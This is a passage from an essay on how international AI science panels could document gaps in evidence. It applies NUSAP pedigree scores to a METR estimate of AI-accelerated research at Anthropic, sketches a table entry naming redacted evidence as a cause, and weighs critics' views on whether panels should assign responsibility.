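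Some farmers suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear site had contaminated the hills before Chernobyl and that officials had covered it up. Wynne reported this suspicion, but none of his four terms describes it. If the farmers were right, officials knew a fact that the farmers were uncertain about. An assessor who wrote "uncertainty" would record the farmers' doubt but not that officials knew the answer.

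NUSAP, which the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced in 1990, is a notation for numbers used in policy. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. In METR's public estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before, the numeral is 1.9, the unit is a multiple of the earlier pace, and the spread is METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The assessment is a judgement of how far to trust these figures. Here it would be that the interval is too narrow, since other reasonable assumptions gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

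The pedigree is a set of scores, usually from 0 to 4, for how the number came about. As an illustration, one might give METR's estimate these scores:

- **Proxy: 2.** Benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, which are only part of what a model does.
- **Empirical basis: 3.** The data are direct measurements, but of a small number of models.
- **Method: 2.** The method is reasonable, but experts could dispute its assumptions about how hard the tasks are.
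- **Validation: 1.** Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's internal models.

The total is 8 out of 16, or 0.5. If an independent team with full access confirmed the estimate, the validation score might rise from 1 to 3 and the total to 10 out of 16, or about 0.63. Pedigree is therefore the most useful of these tools for showing where evidence is weak. But the validation score would also be 1 if Anthropic had deleted the models and nobody could ever rerun them, so an assessor would have to note separately who, if anyone, could improve each score.

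### An illustrative entry for one gap

The UN Panel's seven gaps do not include how far AI speeds up AI research, though both bodies discuss it. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030 if AI began to speed up AI research. The UN Panel reported in July that AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. It called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because models had improved since the tests.

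From that remark, readers learn which way old evidence is likely to be wrong. A panel could also tell them which way evidence that someone has selected is likely to be wrong. The following entry illustrates what a report might print, though neither body has published anything like it.

| Question | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| What is unknown? | How much faster developers improve their models with AI's help than they would without it, and how long any acceleration will last |
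| Who doesn't know? | Governments, scientific panels and most researchers. METR has seen more evidence than they have, and Anthropic more than METR, but both are unsure of the answer |
| Why? | At Anthropic, partly withheld evidence, because the company redacted intermediate measures and forecasts from METR's report. Partly a lack of research, because nobody can observe the same company working without AI. At other developers, the cause is not established |
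| What is the evidence for this cause? | METR's list of what it couldn't discuss, its statement that much of the hidden evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic's letter to a parliamentary committee defending the redactions |
| Which way may the published evidence lean? | Unclear, because developers have reasons to publish both high and low figures |
| What would narrow the gap? | A second reader for the redacted evidence, the same measures from several developers, and trials that randomly assign research tasks to people working with or without AI |

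The entry separates whether Anthropic withheld evidence from how large the speed-up is. Anthropic says it withheld evidence, so that is certain, but the size of the speed-up is still in doubt. A single confidence level would cover only the size of the speed-up.

The direction of bias in the evidence is the hardest part to establish. Companies that sell coding tools benefit from impressive figures such as Google's 75 per cent, which measures code and not the speed of research. A developer that expects rules on fast AI research benefits from modest figures, and Anthropic's public wording in August was more reassuring than its private estimate. Progress may also be slower on tasks that are harder to specify than those in METR's benchmarks. A panel that wrote "unclear" would be telling readers not to assume that these errors cancel out.

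### Whether a panel should name causes

Scientists on international panels have good reason to avoid assigning blame. Their reports are most useful when governments that disagree about much else accept them. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such institutions lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. A panel that accused American companies of hiding evidence might lose the cooperation of both the companies and their government. It might also be wrong, since AI experts aren't necessarily good judges of motives.

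Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the UN Panel tried to look neutral but took a political position by leaving people out of its account. Salvaggio compares the Panel's definition of AI with a 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's definition refers to "human-defined objectives", while the Panel's describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who build them.

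In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) similarly complain that the September brief treats a company's failure as a model's. The press release gives them some support, because it says that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" without saying who overlooked them. But they also quote a passage in which the UN Panel traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices".

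These critics want more than a scientific panel needs to provide. Tucker and colleagues would make legal liability the main concern. Salvaggio attributes the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk, although the report reflects the broad agreement of 40 people. A panel can state who holds the evidence without deciding who is liable or whether the ignorance is intended or structural.

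The critics are right, though, that silence has consequences. Readers who learn only that evidence is thin will probably assume that researchers haven't done the research yet, so a developer that holds the data faces no pressure to release it.

A panel can name the cause of missing evidence and still reach consensus. The UN Panel, which has American, Chinese and Russian members, reported that government experts mainly see the tests that developers choose to share. Panels could limit themselves to causes supported by a document or a direct statement, include the evidence holder's own reason for withholding, and write "cause not established" everywhere else.

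The Safety Report could also collect such statements without any new powers. Before publication, it could send each company that reviews its draft a list of gaps, ask whether the company holds relevant unpublished data, and print the answers and any refusals to reply. A company could lie or decline to answer, but it would find it harder to appear to have nothing to publish.
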